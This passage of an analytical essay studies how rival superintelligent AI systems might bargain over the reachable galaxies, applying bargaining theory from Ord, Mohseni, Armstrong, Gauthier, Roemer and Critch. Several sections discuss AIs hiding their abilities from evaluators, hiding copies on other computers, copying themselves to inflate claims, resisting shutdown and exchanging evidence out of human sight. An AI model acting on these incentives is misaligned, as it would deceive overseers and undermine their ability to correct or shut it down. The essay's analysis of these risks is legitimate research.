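All these figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy has a constant density and drives the accelerating expansion. Ord explains that if the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies. Both stand-alone payoffs could then be infinite, and the rules for dividing claims could not meaningfully subtract or compare them. Two systems from the same planet could still split the sky by direction. Ord doubts that the usable resources would be infinite, though, because most matter might decay before anyone arrived, and other civilizations would eventually be in the way. If the expansion accelerated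 more sharply than expected, it could tear galaxies apart within a finite time, and delay would matter more.

### The chance of succeeding alone

The stand-alone payoffs are nearly equal only if both systems would be sure to expand. People might shut an AI system down before it could launch anything, or it might destroy itself by accident. Ord notes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises a civilization's chance of surviving until launch by one part in five billion. By the same arithmetic, a difference of a few percentage points in the chance of success outweighs any plausible head start.

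Suppose A would have a 90% chance of succeeding without B, and B would have a 30% chance without A. If each system values a chance of getting every galaxy in proportion to its probability, their stand-alone payoffs are 90 and 30. Suppose also that they would be certain to succeed together. They would then have 100 to share, which is 20 less than the sum of their stand-alone payoffs.

| Rule | Shares of A and B if their chances are 90% and 30% | Shares if B's chance rises to 40% |
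|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 80 and 20 | 75 and 25 |
| Proportional shares | 75 and 25 | 69 and 31 |
| Equal awards | 70 and 30 | 60 and 40 |

Under every rule, A now gets at least 40 percentage points more than B, a gap of 8 billion galaxies instead of three. A's better chance presumably comes from advantages it has today, such as more computers, better security or greater usefulness to the people who could switch it off. Present power therefore affects the shares through the probability of success, even though it doesn't directly affect how much a successful system could reach.

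Unlike on the lake, B gains most from a larger claim under equal awards, because that rule pays any claim below half in full.

Each system therefore has a reason to strengthen itself before the bargain, for example by hiding copies on other computers or making people depend on it. A similar worry appears in work on how people should divide space. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, the plan's supplement on space predicts that people who expect space to be divided by bargaining power will compete for stronger positions during the transition to superintelligence instead of cooperating to reduce its risks.

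The baseline can be feasible when success is uncertain. If the chances were 60% and 20%, the stand-alone payoffs would add up to 80, and the systems could split the surplus of 20 equally to get 70 and 30. The result also depends on the assumption that the systems would surely succeed together. If an alliance had only a 90% chance, they would have 90 to share, and the original claims of 90 and 30 would exceed that total by 30. Dividing this loss equally would give them 75 and 15.

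Leaving human resistance out of the calculation could reduce the influence of present power. Hubin and Lambeth's example of the slave owners raises a similar question about whether to imagine a slave free from everyone's coercion. But leaving out resistance treats people who stop an AI system from taking every galaxy as if they were interfering with something that belonged to it. Leaving people out also removes their help. In Mohseni's model, an AI's independence is the fraction of its productivity that it could maintain without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If A could maintain 90% and B only 30%, imagining a world without people would bring back the same unequal claims.

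### Never built, switched off or passive

The chances also depend on why the rival is absent. It might never have existed, people might switch it off today, or it might stay where it is and do nothing.

Suppose A's developer now owns most of the world's AI chips. If A had never existed, B's developer might have bought those chips, and B might have had an 80% chance of success. If people switched A off today and kept its chips from B for long enough, B would have a 30% chance. If A stayed passive but kept using its chips and electricity, B might have only a 10% chance. With the roles reversed, A's chance would be 90% in the first two cases and 85% in the third, because A needs B's resources much less than B needs A's.

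| What happens to the rival | A's chance alone | B's chance alone | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never built | 90% | 80% | 55 | 45 |
| Switched off today | 90% | 30% | 80 | 20 |
| Stays passive | 85% | 10% | 87.5 | 12.5 |

The shares in the first two rows follow the equal-losses rule. In the third row the baseline is feasible, and the systems split the surplus of 5. B gets more than three times as much in the first row as in the last, although the systems are the same in both.

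Mohseni had to make a similar choice, because no AI would exist without the people who built it. The model sets the AI's baseline at what it could produce with all the resources and no contribution from people. Mohseni calls this "a counterfactual on production, not a counterfactual on the origin of the AI." The equivalent for two rival AIs is to imagine switching one off today. The result is easier to estimate than a history in which that AI was never built, but it counts everything each system already holds.

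The history without B is especially hard to imagine because rival AI systems have common causes. Their developers may train them on much of the same data and buy chips from the same factories, and each developer may spend heavily because the other does. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario that starts from the state of the industry in early 2026, has several companies competing for the lead, with none dominant. If B's absence means there was no race, A might not exist yet either. If the race went ahead without B's developer, another company might have bought the same chips and built a system C. A would then have to compete with C, and if C took half of what A expected, A's stand-alone payoff would be 45 instead of 90.

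Imagining that all of a system's rivals are absent restores the larger claim, but it rewards copying. Suppose A and B would each surely succeed alone, and A makes a second copy of itself. Each copy could reach the whole universe if the other copy and B were absent, so there are now three claims of 100. Every rule gives each claimant a third, and A's two copies get 67 between them. An AI system that copies itself doubles its total claim, unlike a fishing company that splits in two, so it gains even under equal losses and proportional shares.

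Commenters on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* raised the same problem for human beings. The post suggests dividing space in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light years of Earth and leaving each shell beyond that to a later competition or civic process. One commenter replied that people would clone themselves to win the later rounds. The author suggested counting all of a person's clones as one party. For AI systems, the rule would also have to cover successors that run on different code but pursue the same goals.

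The post's staged division could still help two AI systems that cannot agree on a counterfactual. It would begin well inside the Milky Way, so almost everything would remain undivided. If they waited a thousand years to settle the rest, each would lose about 3,000 galaxies out of billions. The danger is that whichever system did better in the first round would be stronger in the next.

### Claims that nobody can test

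Neither system can find out how it would do alone, because the test would be to switch off its rival and try to take the universe. This makes it hard to detect when a system exaggerates its chances in order to get a larger share.

When people are evaluating B, it has a reason to understate its abilities instead. Mohseni considers an AI whose developers would halt it if they knew how capable it was. The AI benefits from hiding its abilities if the loss from hiding them is less than (1 − η)V, where η is the probability that the evaluation detects the concealment and V is the value to the AI of being allowed to continue. If V is 10 and evaluators catch 40% of concealment, the AI benefits whenever that loss is less than 6. When highly capable systems are not too common, all of them do best to hide their abilities, including those that share people's goals. People then learn little about capability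 from an evaluation, and concealment does not prove bad intentions.

The two incentives conflict if people can see what the systems tell each other. Evidence that convinces A that B could overcome human resistance would also give people a reason to shut B down, which would lower B's chance of overcoming that resistance. This might discourage B from boasting. But the systems could avoid this conflict by exchanging evidence in private, and a system that usually hides its abilities could explain away a poor test result by saying it had held back.

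### How much are more galaxies worth?

All these calculations treat half the galaxies as half as good as all of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, discussed this assumption in the comments on Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022). Wentworth noted that the CoCo value of Kalai and Kalai requires a resource like money, in amounts small enough that each party's utility rises roughly in proportion to it. Kokotajlo replied that the amounts at stake would be too large in the games that matter most, such as superintelligent systems deciding what to do with the universe. Wentworth agreed but guessed, saying he had not looked into it, that the method might need utility to be linear only for small changes.

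A stand-alone payoff compares having the whole reachable universe with having part of it. That difference is large, so linearity on the margin isn't enough to evaluate it, though it would be enough to value a small side payment once the systems were close to a deal.

Suppose A's payoff is proportional to its share of the galaxies, while B's is proportional to the square root of its share. A quarter of the galaxies is then half as good for B as all of them. If both would surely succeed alone, and they divide the galaxies so that each gets the same fraction of its ideal payoff, A gets 62% of the galaxies and B gets 38%, which gives each 62% of its ideal payoff. The equal-losses rule gives the same division if the ideal outcome counts as 100 for both. But utility scales are arbitrary, and if B's ideal counts as 200, the rule gives B 54% of the galaxies. Using it therefore requires a way to compare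 the systems' losses. The systems could avoid this comparison by counting galaxies instead of utility, but they would then ignore how much each values additional galaxies.

Diminishing returns matter even more when success is uncertain. With the square-root payoff, a 30% chance of everything is worth only as much to B as a certain 9% of the galaxies. If A still has a 90% chance and a proportional payoff, it needs 90% of the galaxies to do as well as it would alone. The two requirements add up to 99%, so the baseline is feasible after all. B ends up with between 9% and 10%, about half of what it would get under equal losses if both payoffs were proportional, because diminishing returns make the gamble worth less to B.

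Payoffs at this scale may be nearly proportional to resources. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* grants that luxuries bring steeply diminishing returns, but argues that a thousand galaxies could support about a thousand times as many years of life as one. Mohseni points out that an AI with an open-ended goal can use any resources it gets. People probably have more modest needs. In Mohseni's illustrative formula, if AI makes resources four times as productive for people, half of all resources gives them 88% of the benefit of having everything. An AI system whose goals were that easy to satisfy would lose little by sharing, so its rival's claim to everything would cause much less conflict.

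Systems with different goals may not want the same galaxies. Ord calculates that a civilization could bring matter back together only from within half the maximum distance it could reach, a region with about 2 billion galaxies. Suppose B wants to gather matter for one long project, while A wants as many galaxies as possible, wherever they are. A can take the outer 18 billion without B losing anything it wants, so they only need to bargain over the inner 2 billion. If each gives up the same fraction of its ideal, each loses only about 9%, instead of the 50% it would lose if both wanted everything.

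### Rivals that care what happens far away

Suppose the systems divide the galaxies evenly and never meet again. If A cares only about its own half, the division ends their dealings. But A may also care about what B does with the other half, for example if B creates minds that suffer.

Suppose A loses half a unit for every unit B holds. If B had never existed, A would have had 100 units. If B exists but never sends a signal or a probe into A's galaxies, each holds 50 units and A's payoff is 50 − 25 = 25. The two versions of the no-interaction baseline therefore differ by 75 units, and more distance between A and B does not reduce the difference.

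Counting A's concern raises its share. Under equal losses, A now gets 60 units and B gets 40. A loses 20 from B's holdings, so its payoff is 60 − 20 = 40, and each side falls 60 short of its ideal of 100. If A lost three units for every unit B held, it would get 80. A could therefore gain by exaggerating its concern or by modifying itself to feel it more strongly. Ignoring the concern, as Gauthier would ignore envy, would prevent this. But it would also leave out an objection to mass suffering, which may be what A cares about most.

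The choice of baseline also determines which system bears the loss from restraint. Suppose B could avoid creating the suffering by giving up 2 units. If the baseline is B's non-existence, A can demand that restraint without offering anything in return. If the baseline is non-interference, bargaining starts from (25, 50). Restraint raises the total from 75 to 98, and an even split of the extra 23 gives A 36.5 and B 61.5. To reach that split, A must transfer 13.5 units to B, even though restraint reduces B's payoff by only 2. B would then have a reason to choose uses of its galaxies that A finds horrible, so it could gain from an unspoken threat under a baseline meant to exclude threats.

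Even if A keeps its side of a deal, it may never know whether B has done the same. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to produce as much pleasure as possible, which is what Andy values, and in return Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl may look the same as one running anything else. If Andy cheats, any evidence of it takes about two million years to reach Earl, who will have kept his promise all that time and received nothing in return.

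Physical separation has limits too. Space may favour defenders, so each system could hold its own galaxies without much fear of conquest. But then nobody could stop a system that created suffering on a vast scale. Forethought also mentions false vacuum decay, a speculative process that would destroy all matter inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If physics allows someone to trigger it, a system could kill its neighbours without leaving its own territory.

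Forethought's proposed remedy, taken from the AI Futures Project's supplement on space, is to put a "nightwatchman" on every probe. This superintelligent AI system would have enough power over the new settlement to enforce a short universal code that protects property and forbids attempts to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. It would also stop any probe that lacked a copy of it or broke rules against racing, and it could enforce voluntary contracts between distant settlements. A would then not have to pay B to refrain from creating suffering, because the code would already forbid it.

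Two rival AI systems would have to agree on the code and on who builds the nightwatchman before either launches anything. Ord's figures suggest that they could negotiate for centuries and lose little, if each could be sure that the other wasn't preparing to launch early. But they would be bargaining over the code itself, and B could ask for more galaxies in return for accepting a ban on something it wanted to do. Forethought also sees a risk that a bad code would be locked in forever, and that a single flaw would affect every settlement at once. It would probably oppose the scheme without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

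Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. Ord expects every group of galaxies to be isolated after about 150 billion years. A disaster in one group could then no longer spread to the rest, but suffering could continue there unseen. Ord thinks that most computation could happen after that, because a colder universe would allow far more of it for the same energy. If A cares about what happens in B's galaxies, most of what it cares about may therefore happen when it can no longer observe or punish B. A would need either a nightwatchman there that never switched off or good reason, before they lost contact, to trust B's goals.

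## How a fallback without threats keeps earlier power

A no-interaction baseline gives a large fallback to any party that could do a great deal alone, whether it owes its position to work, luck or theft. Stuart Armstrong's *Gains from trade* (2013) discusses an extreme case.

### A slug and a galaxy

Armstrong imagines the New Republic from Star Wars, with a whole galaxy's fleets and factories, meeting a slug that may own one leaf. If the two put their preferences on a common scale and gave them equal weight, a sizeable part of the galaxy's output would go to the slug. The Republic would never accept this. Armstrong also doubts it would be fair, because the Republic combines the preferences of countless individuals.

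He starts instead from a "default point", at which each party builds only for itself and keeps what it has. To make the default obvious, he puts the Republic and the slug at opposite ends of a wormhole that lets through only safe and simple goods. The Republic can't squash the slug, so if they don't trade, the Republic keeps its galaxy and the slug keeps its leaf.

Armstrong also uses the default to tell threats from offers. A threat makes the other party's default worse, and an offer improves on it. If the Republic says it will burn the leaf unless the slug cooperates, that is a threat, because the slug has the leaf by default. If the Republic says it will keep its fertilizer, it is only declining to trade. But suppose the Republic took the leaf last week. A proposal to sell it back is an offer if the default is today's holdings, but closer to a ransom demand if the default is last month's.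 Armstrong assumes that a definite default exists and leaves open how to establish it.

In his view, a party to a trade is really offering influence over its own decisions. His Mutual Worth solution therefore scales each party's utility by how much it would gain from controlling the other's decisions as well as its own. The default counts as 0, and the outcome the party would choose with that control counts as 1. The parties then choose the outcome with the highest sum of scaled utilities.

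The Republic would gain at most one leaf by controlling the slug, so that leaf counts as 1 on the Republic's scale. If the slug controlled the Republic, it would gain a galaxy devoted to making leaves, so one extra leaf counts for almost nothing on the slug's scale. The Republic's wishes therefore dominate the sum, which Armstrong thinks is appropriate given the difference in power.

Unlike Nash's rule, Mutual Worth can leave a party worse off than its default. If the best available sum comes from an outcome worth 1/2 to one party and −1/4 to the other, the second party has to accept the loss. Armstrong points out that the winner can gain at most 1 and the sum can't fall below 0, so the loser never loses more than it might have gained from controlling the other, which for the Republic is the value of a leaf.

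He also thinks that parties who don't know whom they will meet should accept the risk. Suppose the best equal outcome gives both parties 0.5 on this scale, and another outcome gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the equal outcome, while Mutual Worth picks the unequal one. A party equally likely to be on either side averages 0.65 under Mutual Worth, compared with 0.5 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

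### A small lead that takes everything

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, tested the rule on simple cases in the comments on *Gains from trade*. In one, Alice and Carol both value resources in proportion to the amount, and Alice has slightly more. Say Alice has 51 units and Carol has 49. Alice would gain 49 units by controlling Carol, so each unit counts for 1/49 on her scale. Carol would gain 51 by controlling Alice, so each unit counts for 1/51 on hers. Moving a unit from Carol to Alice therefore always raises the sum, so Alice ends up with all 100 because she started with more.

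In Wei Dai's other case, Alice and Bob have one unit each. Alice again values resources in proportion to the amount. Bob's first unit is worth 1 to him, the next 0.9 of a unit adds only 0.1, and anything beyond that adds nothing. Control of Alice's unit would therefore raise his utility by 0.1. Scaling this gain to 1 multiplies his utility by ten. Bob ends up with 1.9 units and Alice with 0.1, although he hardly wants the extra 0.9.

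Another commenter noticed that the rule can make a party refuse a gift. With 51 units to Carol's 49, Alice might turn down 10 more units if accepting them also gave Carol 14, because Carol would then have 63 to Alice's 61 and would take all 124. One reply suggested setting the default before the gift arrived.

Armstrong accepted Wei Dai's calculations. When both parties value resources in proportion to the amount, the possible outcomes form a straight line, and any rule that maximizes a sum almost always leads to one end of it. He didn't think a point in the middle was necessarily better, because a utility scale should already include any dislike of risk. He attributed Bob's 1.9 units to the small amount of utility Bob would gain from controlling Alice, not to diminishing returns as such. For example, if Alice's utility jumped to 2 once she had 1.05 units, she would get 1.05 and Bob would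 get 0.95.

The parties could also restrict the rule to deals that improve on the default for both of them. In both of Wei Dai's cases, they would then keep what they had. Armstrong thought a party that knew nothing about its future partners would lose more than it gained from this restriction. Wei Dai replied with an example in which Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing. Without the restriction, Alice might lose everything to Carol or gain the little that Dave has. Armstrong agreed that Alice would prefer a different rule, and said he had been assuming "maximum ignorance" about whom one might meet. This is a strong assumption, because most parties know roughly whether they are rich or poor.

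The richer player doesn't always come out ahead under Mutual Worth. In response to a commenter's example in which Alice has $1,000 and Bob has $1,100, Armstrong supplied preferences that send all $2,100 to Alice. Both value taking everything at 1 and keeping their own money at 0, but losing everything is worth −1 to Alice and only −0.5 to Bob. Their utilities therefore sum to 0.5 if Alice takes the money and 0 if Bob does.

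The commenter replied that the stronger party still wins whenever the two want much the same things, and gave the example of a treasure that they can recover fully only by working together. Suppose the whole treasure is worth 100 to each of them, Bob could recover 20 alone, and Alice could recover nothing. Bob would gain 80 by controlling Alice, and Alice would gain 100 by controlling Bob. Because Bob's possible gain is smaller, each item counts for more on his scale, and Mutual Worth gives him the whole treasure. Splitting the gains evenly from the same default would give him 60 and Alice 40. Armstrong expected real preferences to vary enough for Alice to get the items she especially wanted. When preferences are this similar, though, Mutual Worth increases an early lead, while an even split of the gains leaves it unchanged.

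### Lying about what one wants

All these rules use the parties' reports of what they want. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, from July 2013, Armstrong shows that lying remains possible even if an outside authority fixes the default. A party that knows the other's preferences can obtain any single outcome the rule allows by falsely claiming to dislike all the alternatives so much that the rule no longer considers them. This works under Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Mutual Worth.

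Suppose Alice and Bob each get 0 by default, can't make side payments, and can choose among three deals worth (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8). Under Nash's rule they choose (5, 5). If Alice claims that the second deal would leave her with −5 and the third with −20, only the first seems to benefit them both, and she gets 8. A smaller lie might not be enough, because Nash's rule also allows lotteries between deals.

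If Bob lies in the same way to get the third deal, no deal or lottery appears to benefit both of them. They stay at the default and get 0 each, instead of the 5 they could have had by being honest. Armstrong leaves open whether small lies do much damage, and whether lying helps a party who doesn't know the other's preferences.

The lie depends on knowing the other party's preferences, so the party with better information has an advantage. An AI system that can predict its rival much better than the rival can predict it could take most of the gains, even if the default gives both the same payoff.

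### Why each side keeps what it brought

Mutual Worth is an unusual rule, but earlier power also passes into the deal under the ordinary even split. If the best joint total is S = d1 + d2 + g, where g is the gain from cooperation, the formula for parties who can make side payments reduces to

x1 = d1 + g/2

and x2 = d2 + g/2, so each party keeps its whole endowment, meaning what it could produce alone.

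Suppose Hill Farm could produce 30 a year by itself and Valley Farm could produce 10, and sharing machinery would add 20. A deal that splits the gain equally gives Hill 40 and Valley 20. Suppose that just before the farms fix the baseline, Hill seizes a field from Valley that yields 5 a year. The fallback becomes 35 for Hill and 5 for Valley, and the deal gives Hill 45 and Valley 15, so Hill keeps the full yield of the field it seized.

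If the farms had used a fallback that counted threats, Hill would also have won exactly 5 by threatening to seize the field if the talks failed. Under the no-interaction baseline, that threat gains Hill nothing, but Hill can get the same result by taking the field early. Anyone who expects such a baseline to be adopted therefore has a reason to act beforehand.

A party usually gains less by destroying things than by taking them. If Hill burned crops worth 5 a year to Valley, the joint total would fall to 55, and the deal would give Hill 40 and Valley 15, so Hill would gain nothing. Hill does gain if it damages only Valley's ability to manage alone. Suppose Hill blocks a road that Valley would need only if the farms didn't cooperate. Valley's fallback drops by 5 to 5, but the total stays at 60, so Hill gets 42.5, a gain of half the drop in Valley's fallback.

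A party can also profit from another's bad luck without having done anything wrong. John Locke discussed such a case in *Venditio*, a short work on fair prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. Suppose that if the two had never met, the captain would have lost £10,000 and the merchant could have sold the anchor to someone else for £100. The sale then creates a surplus of £9,900, and an even split of it sets the price at £5,050. So a no-interaction baseline, which Gauthier derived from Locke's proviso, permits almost exactly the price that Locke condemned. *Exploitation* notes that someone can be better off than with no transaction and still worse off than with a fair one. Locke used the market price as his standard of fairness,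 but there is no market price when there is only one buyer and one seller.

### Weapons and computers

A weapon that is useful only against the other party adds nothing to what its owner could do alone. If Hill spends 4 a year on guns, its endowment falls to 26, and the deal gives it 36 instead of 40. Suppose instead that the fallback is what would happen if the talks failed, and that the guns would let Hill take all of Valley's 10. The fallback is then 36 for Hill and 0 for Valley, and the deal gives Hill 46. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) models two countries that dispute a resource. It finds that they may arm for leverage even when they expect a peaceful settlement, though usually less than they would for war. They arm more under rules that give more weight to each side's prospects in a war.

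Many things that make a party dangerous also make it productive. A large stock of computers can run a business, design medicines or break into a rival's network. A no-interaction baseline ignores the break-in but counts the business and the medicines. Suppose two AI systems have endowments of 30 and 10, and would gain a total of 20 by cooperating, which they would split equally. If the first spends 4 on computers that produce 10, its endowment rises to 36 and its share rises from 40 to 46, while the second still gets 20.

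If the computers are newly made and anyone can order more, rewarding this investment seems harmless, since it creates wealth and takes nothing from the rival. But if only one batch is for sale and the second system could have used it equally well, the second would have ended up with 26 and the first with 40. Whichever system buys the batch first keeps that advantage in the deal, so both still have a reason to race for chips, even though this baseline gives them no reason to buy weapons.

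The baseline can also reward waste. Suppose Hill spends 2 a year on spare machinery that would raise its output by 8 if it farmed alone, but that it doesn't otherwise need. Its fallback rises to 36, while the farms' joint total falls to 58. Hill then gets 42 and Valley gets 16, so Hill gains 2 from machines it never uses and Valley loses 4. Such spending benefits the owner whenever it raises what the owner could produce alone by more than twice its cost.

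Dual-use capacity matters even to two AI systems with nearly equal claims to the reachable universe, unless both are certain to survive long enough to expand.

### Earlier dates, returned property and equal shares

One way to deprive Hill of its gain from the stolen field is to set the baseline at a date before the seizure. The fallback returns to (30, 10) and the shares to 40 and 20. The farms must then agree on how far back to go, and each will favour the date that gives it more. Suppose each started with 15, after which Hill prospered through hard work and Valley lost part of its land to floods. If the baseline is the starting date, the fallback is (15, 15) and each farm gets 30. This removes the effect of the theft, but it also takes away what Hill earned by its work.

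The date can go back even further, to before anyone knew who would be strong. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* shows how much this could demand. Because the millionth digit of pi is odd, a being called Omega has put an agent that wants only paperclips in control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put an agent that wants only staples in control of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

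The staple agent now asks for control. It argues that before they knew the digit, both agents would have wanted to commit to handing over control. If each thought odd and even equally likely, such a deal would have multiplied both agents' expected output by ten billion. But the paperclip agent now knows the digit, and if it honoured the imaginary deal, it would lose all its paperclips and gain nothing. It can object, as Carlsmith did to Gauthier, that nobody actually made the deal.

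Hill loses less if past seizures are corrected than if the fallback is set at a distant date. Hill gives back the field, at least when calculating the fallback, and keeps whatever it earned honestly. Gauthier's proviso has this effect when it excludes gains from theft before the bargain, and Nozick's theory of property includes a principle for correcting past injustices. It is difficult to work out what would have happened without the seizure. If Hill has improved the field so that it now yields 8, returning it makes the fallback (30, 13) and the shares 40 and 23. If Hill owes Valley only the original 5, the fallback is (33, 10) and the shares are 43 and 20.

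Correction also leaves in place any advantage that nobody stole. The economist John Roemer thought unequal ownership under capitalism came partly from "robbery and plunder". Veneziani (2008), in *Exploitation, inequality, and power*, reports that Roemer also traced it to luck and differences in skill and willingness to save, which he regarded as morally arbitrary. A system that leads because its developer ordered chips early has robbed nobody, so correction would not remove its lead.

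Roemer's own test, in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation* (1992), ignores how the inequality arose. It divides a society into a group and everyone else, and counts the others as exploiting the group if three conditions hold. First, the group would be better off if it withdrew with an equal per-person share of society's transferable productive assets, such as land and machines. Second, the others would be worse off if they withdrew with their own equal share. Third, the others would be worse off if the group left with only what it now owns. Under the third condition, a rich island does not exploit a poor one with which it has no dealings.

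Roemer's model of a corn economy shows how this differs from a no-interaction baseline. Everyone needs a bushel of corn a week, which takes six days to grow without seed corn and three days with it. There is enough seed for half the population, and a few people own all of it. The owners hire workers for a bushel a week, and because so many people want the jobs, the working week stays at six days. The workers own nothing, so if they left with only what they own, they would still work six days. Measured from that fallback, they have lost nothing. With an equal share of the seed, everyone could manage on four and a half days. The workers would gain a day and a half, and the owners would have to work four and a half days instead of none. If the workers left without any seed, the owners would have to work three days a week themselves, so all three conditions hold.

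Roemer designed the test to identify exploitation, and using it to set a fallback goes further than he did. For the farms, it would mean pooling the land and machines and dividing them equally. Suppose the farms could produce a total of 40 separately, with 10 coming from the skill of Hill's farmer and 30 from assets. The test lets Hill's farmer keep the 10, and each farm gets 15 from assets. Hill's fallback is then 25 and the other farm's is 15, and their shares are 35 and 25.

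Counting per person also answers Armstrong's worry about the slug, since in a republic of a trillion citizens the slug's equal share would be about a trillionth of the galaxy's assets, which is still a lot for a slug. AI systems fit the test less well, because a system that can copy itself can increase its number of shares, and its skills lie in software that others could copy. Someone would have to decide whether to treat that software like the farmer's skill or like the land.

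Veneziani objects that a test based only on ownership leaves out power, which he considers an essential part of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Exploitation* mentions that Roemer revised his definition after 1982, partly to deal with dominance. A fallback based on equal shares would leave out power too. One farm could still threaten the other after an equal division, so the fallback would need a separate rule against threats.

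Viminitz's objection applies to all these remedies because, if the talks failed, Hill would still have the stolen field and could produce 35 by itself.

| Fallback | Hill's share | Valley's share | Hill's gain over farming alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's holdings (35, 5) | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Stolen field returned (30, 10) | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Equal shares of assets, skills kept (25, 15) | 35 | 25 | 0 |
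| Starting date (15, 15) | 30 | 30 | −5 |

If Hill has to return the field on paper, it still does better by agreeing than by farming alone, though it would rather hold out for 45. It has no reason to agree under equal shares and would walk away under the starting date. Unlike a coercer who turns down a baseline without threats, Hill can refuse without threatening anyone, just by continuing to farm the land it holds.

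Hill is most likely to accept today as the date. If both farms agreed to use their present holdings in every later bargain, Hill would keep its 45, and neither could improve its terms by seizing another field. Valley would have to accept the theft that has already happened. Honest growth would also count for less than before. If Hill found a way to produce 10 more, the extra would become part of the gain from cooperation, and Hill would keep only 5. A party that expects to grow much faster than its rival may therefore prefer to leave the date open.

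## Boundaries as a protected place to walk away to

Hill Farm can turn down a deal because it can go on farming by itself, but only if Valley Farm doesn't burn its crops in revenge. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch built a proposal on this point. Negotiators often treat a party's fallback, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), as a fixed number. Critch objects that what people do after talks can depend on what happened during them. For example, someone who receives an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation may have the other person arrested instead of just going home.

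A fallback is therefore constant only if something protects it from the negotiation. For many people, home is a protected fallback. They can break off talks, go there and do as they like, because others mostly mind their own business and don't attack them there. Critch also thinks such a place could supply a zero point for measuring gains, which a party's preferences alone don't provide.

Critch uses "boundary" to mean something that really separates a living system from its surroundings, not just a line the system would like others to respect. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders.

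On the fishing companies' lake, A's share of the joint 100 depends on how much the boundary protects. It is 80 if nothing protects B's nets, 65 if guards protect the nets but the companies still race for the same fish, and 60 if a barrier keeps each company to its own shore.

The guards don't have to be perfect. If A sent boats to cut the nets, A would lose 15 in fishing whether or not the boats got through, and B would lose 45 if they did. If the boats get through with probability p, the threat changes A's share by (45p − 15)/2, so A gains from it only if p is more than a third.

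### Walls, conventions and imagined agreements

Critch suggests looking first for a physical boundary strong enough to withdraw behind. If there is none, a social convention may protect a weaker one. If there is no such convention, Critch asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew which positions they would occupy. If so, they might already have agreed "acausally", meaning that each worked out, without contact, what the other would accept.

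Gauthier's example of the master and slave shows how the search for a boundary might go. The slave's skin is a physical boundary, but it doesn't stop the guards. The law of a slave society protects the master's claim to the slave, not the slave's body. The remaining option is an imagined agreement, made by a man who doesn't know which of the two he will be. He might well agree that neither may coerce the other. Each could then make 30 by working alone, which is the fallback Gauthier wants. But unlike a locked door, an imagined agreement protects the slave only if the master chooses to honour it.

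Whether the parties would have agreed also depends on what happens if talks fail. The fishing companies share 100 whenever they reach a deal, so a company with an equal chance of being A or B expects 50 from successful talks, whatever the fallback. Suppose that one negotiation in ten fails. If failure leads to cut nets, with payoffs of (20, −40), the company expects 44 overall. If each company instead keeps to its own shore, it expects 48, so it would agree to respect the shores. Suppose instead that A is strong enough to win 65 in a struggle and leave B with 5. The struggle yields 70 in total and the separate shores only 60, so the company would expect 48.5 without the boundary. It would then agree to the boundary only if it disliked risk.

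*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* explains differently how an unspoken agreement could arise. It describes a game in which members of very different civilizations have to say whether stealing is good or bad, and try to give the same answer with little or no communication. Stealing here means violating another agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Any group that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where they are, and groups that must constantly guard against each other waste effort. Arguing that stealing is good is much harder. The players can all notice this difference and expect the others to notice it, so they should all answer "bad".

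However, the essay distinguishes recognizing a norm from following it. Company A could know that every civilization would condemn net-cutting and still do it. The definition also excludes stable predation, in which everyone already expects the pattern of taking. If B had paid A a yearly tribute for decades, A might not be stealing in this sense, even if B paid only because A was stronger.

### Measuring what crosses a boundary

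Critch later gave boundaries a formal definition, which *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains in simpler terms. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two parts of a system, so someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.

Critch divides the world into the system's inside, the environment and the boundary between them. The boundary has an active part, which the inside mainly controls, and a passive part, which the environment mainly controls. In a person, these correspond roughly to actions and perceptions. The blanket is "directed" because influence should flow out through actions and in through perceptions.

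Two quantities measure how far a real boundary falls short of this. Infiltration is the information that the environment carries about the system's next internal state and actions, beyond what its present internal state, actions and perceptions already reveal:

infiltration = I(inside′, actions′ ; environment | inside, actions, perceptions)

The primes mark the next moment, and I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Exfiltration is the same measure for influence that leaves the inside without passing through actions. Both are averaged or otherwise combined over time, and a perfect boundary has zero of each.

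If A radios B an offer and B's manager decides how to respond, the influence passes through B's perceptions and adds nothing to infiltration. Infiltration does increase if A secretly alters the plans stored in B's computer.

Some boundary crossings are welcome, as when a homeowner lets an electrician in to repair a thermostat, an example from Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022). But the electrician would violate a boundary by using the thermostat to send messages from the owner's email account, because the owner agreed only to repairs.

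Under this definition, outsiders can often check a boundary by measuring information flows, while they can only infer preferences from behaviour. Critch gives this as the main reason to expect boundaries to play a special role in bargaining. A party can pretend to hate every deal but one, as in Armstrong's examples of lying, but it would have more trouble faking a boundary.

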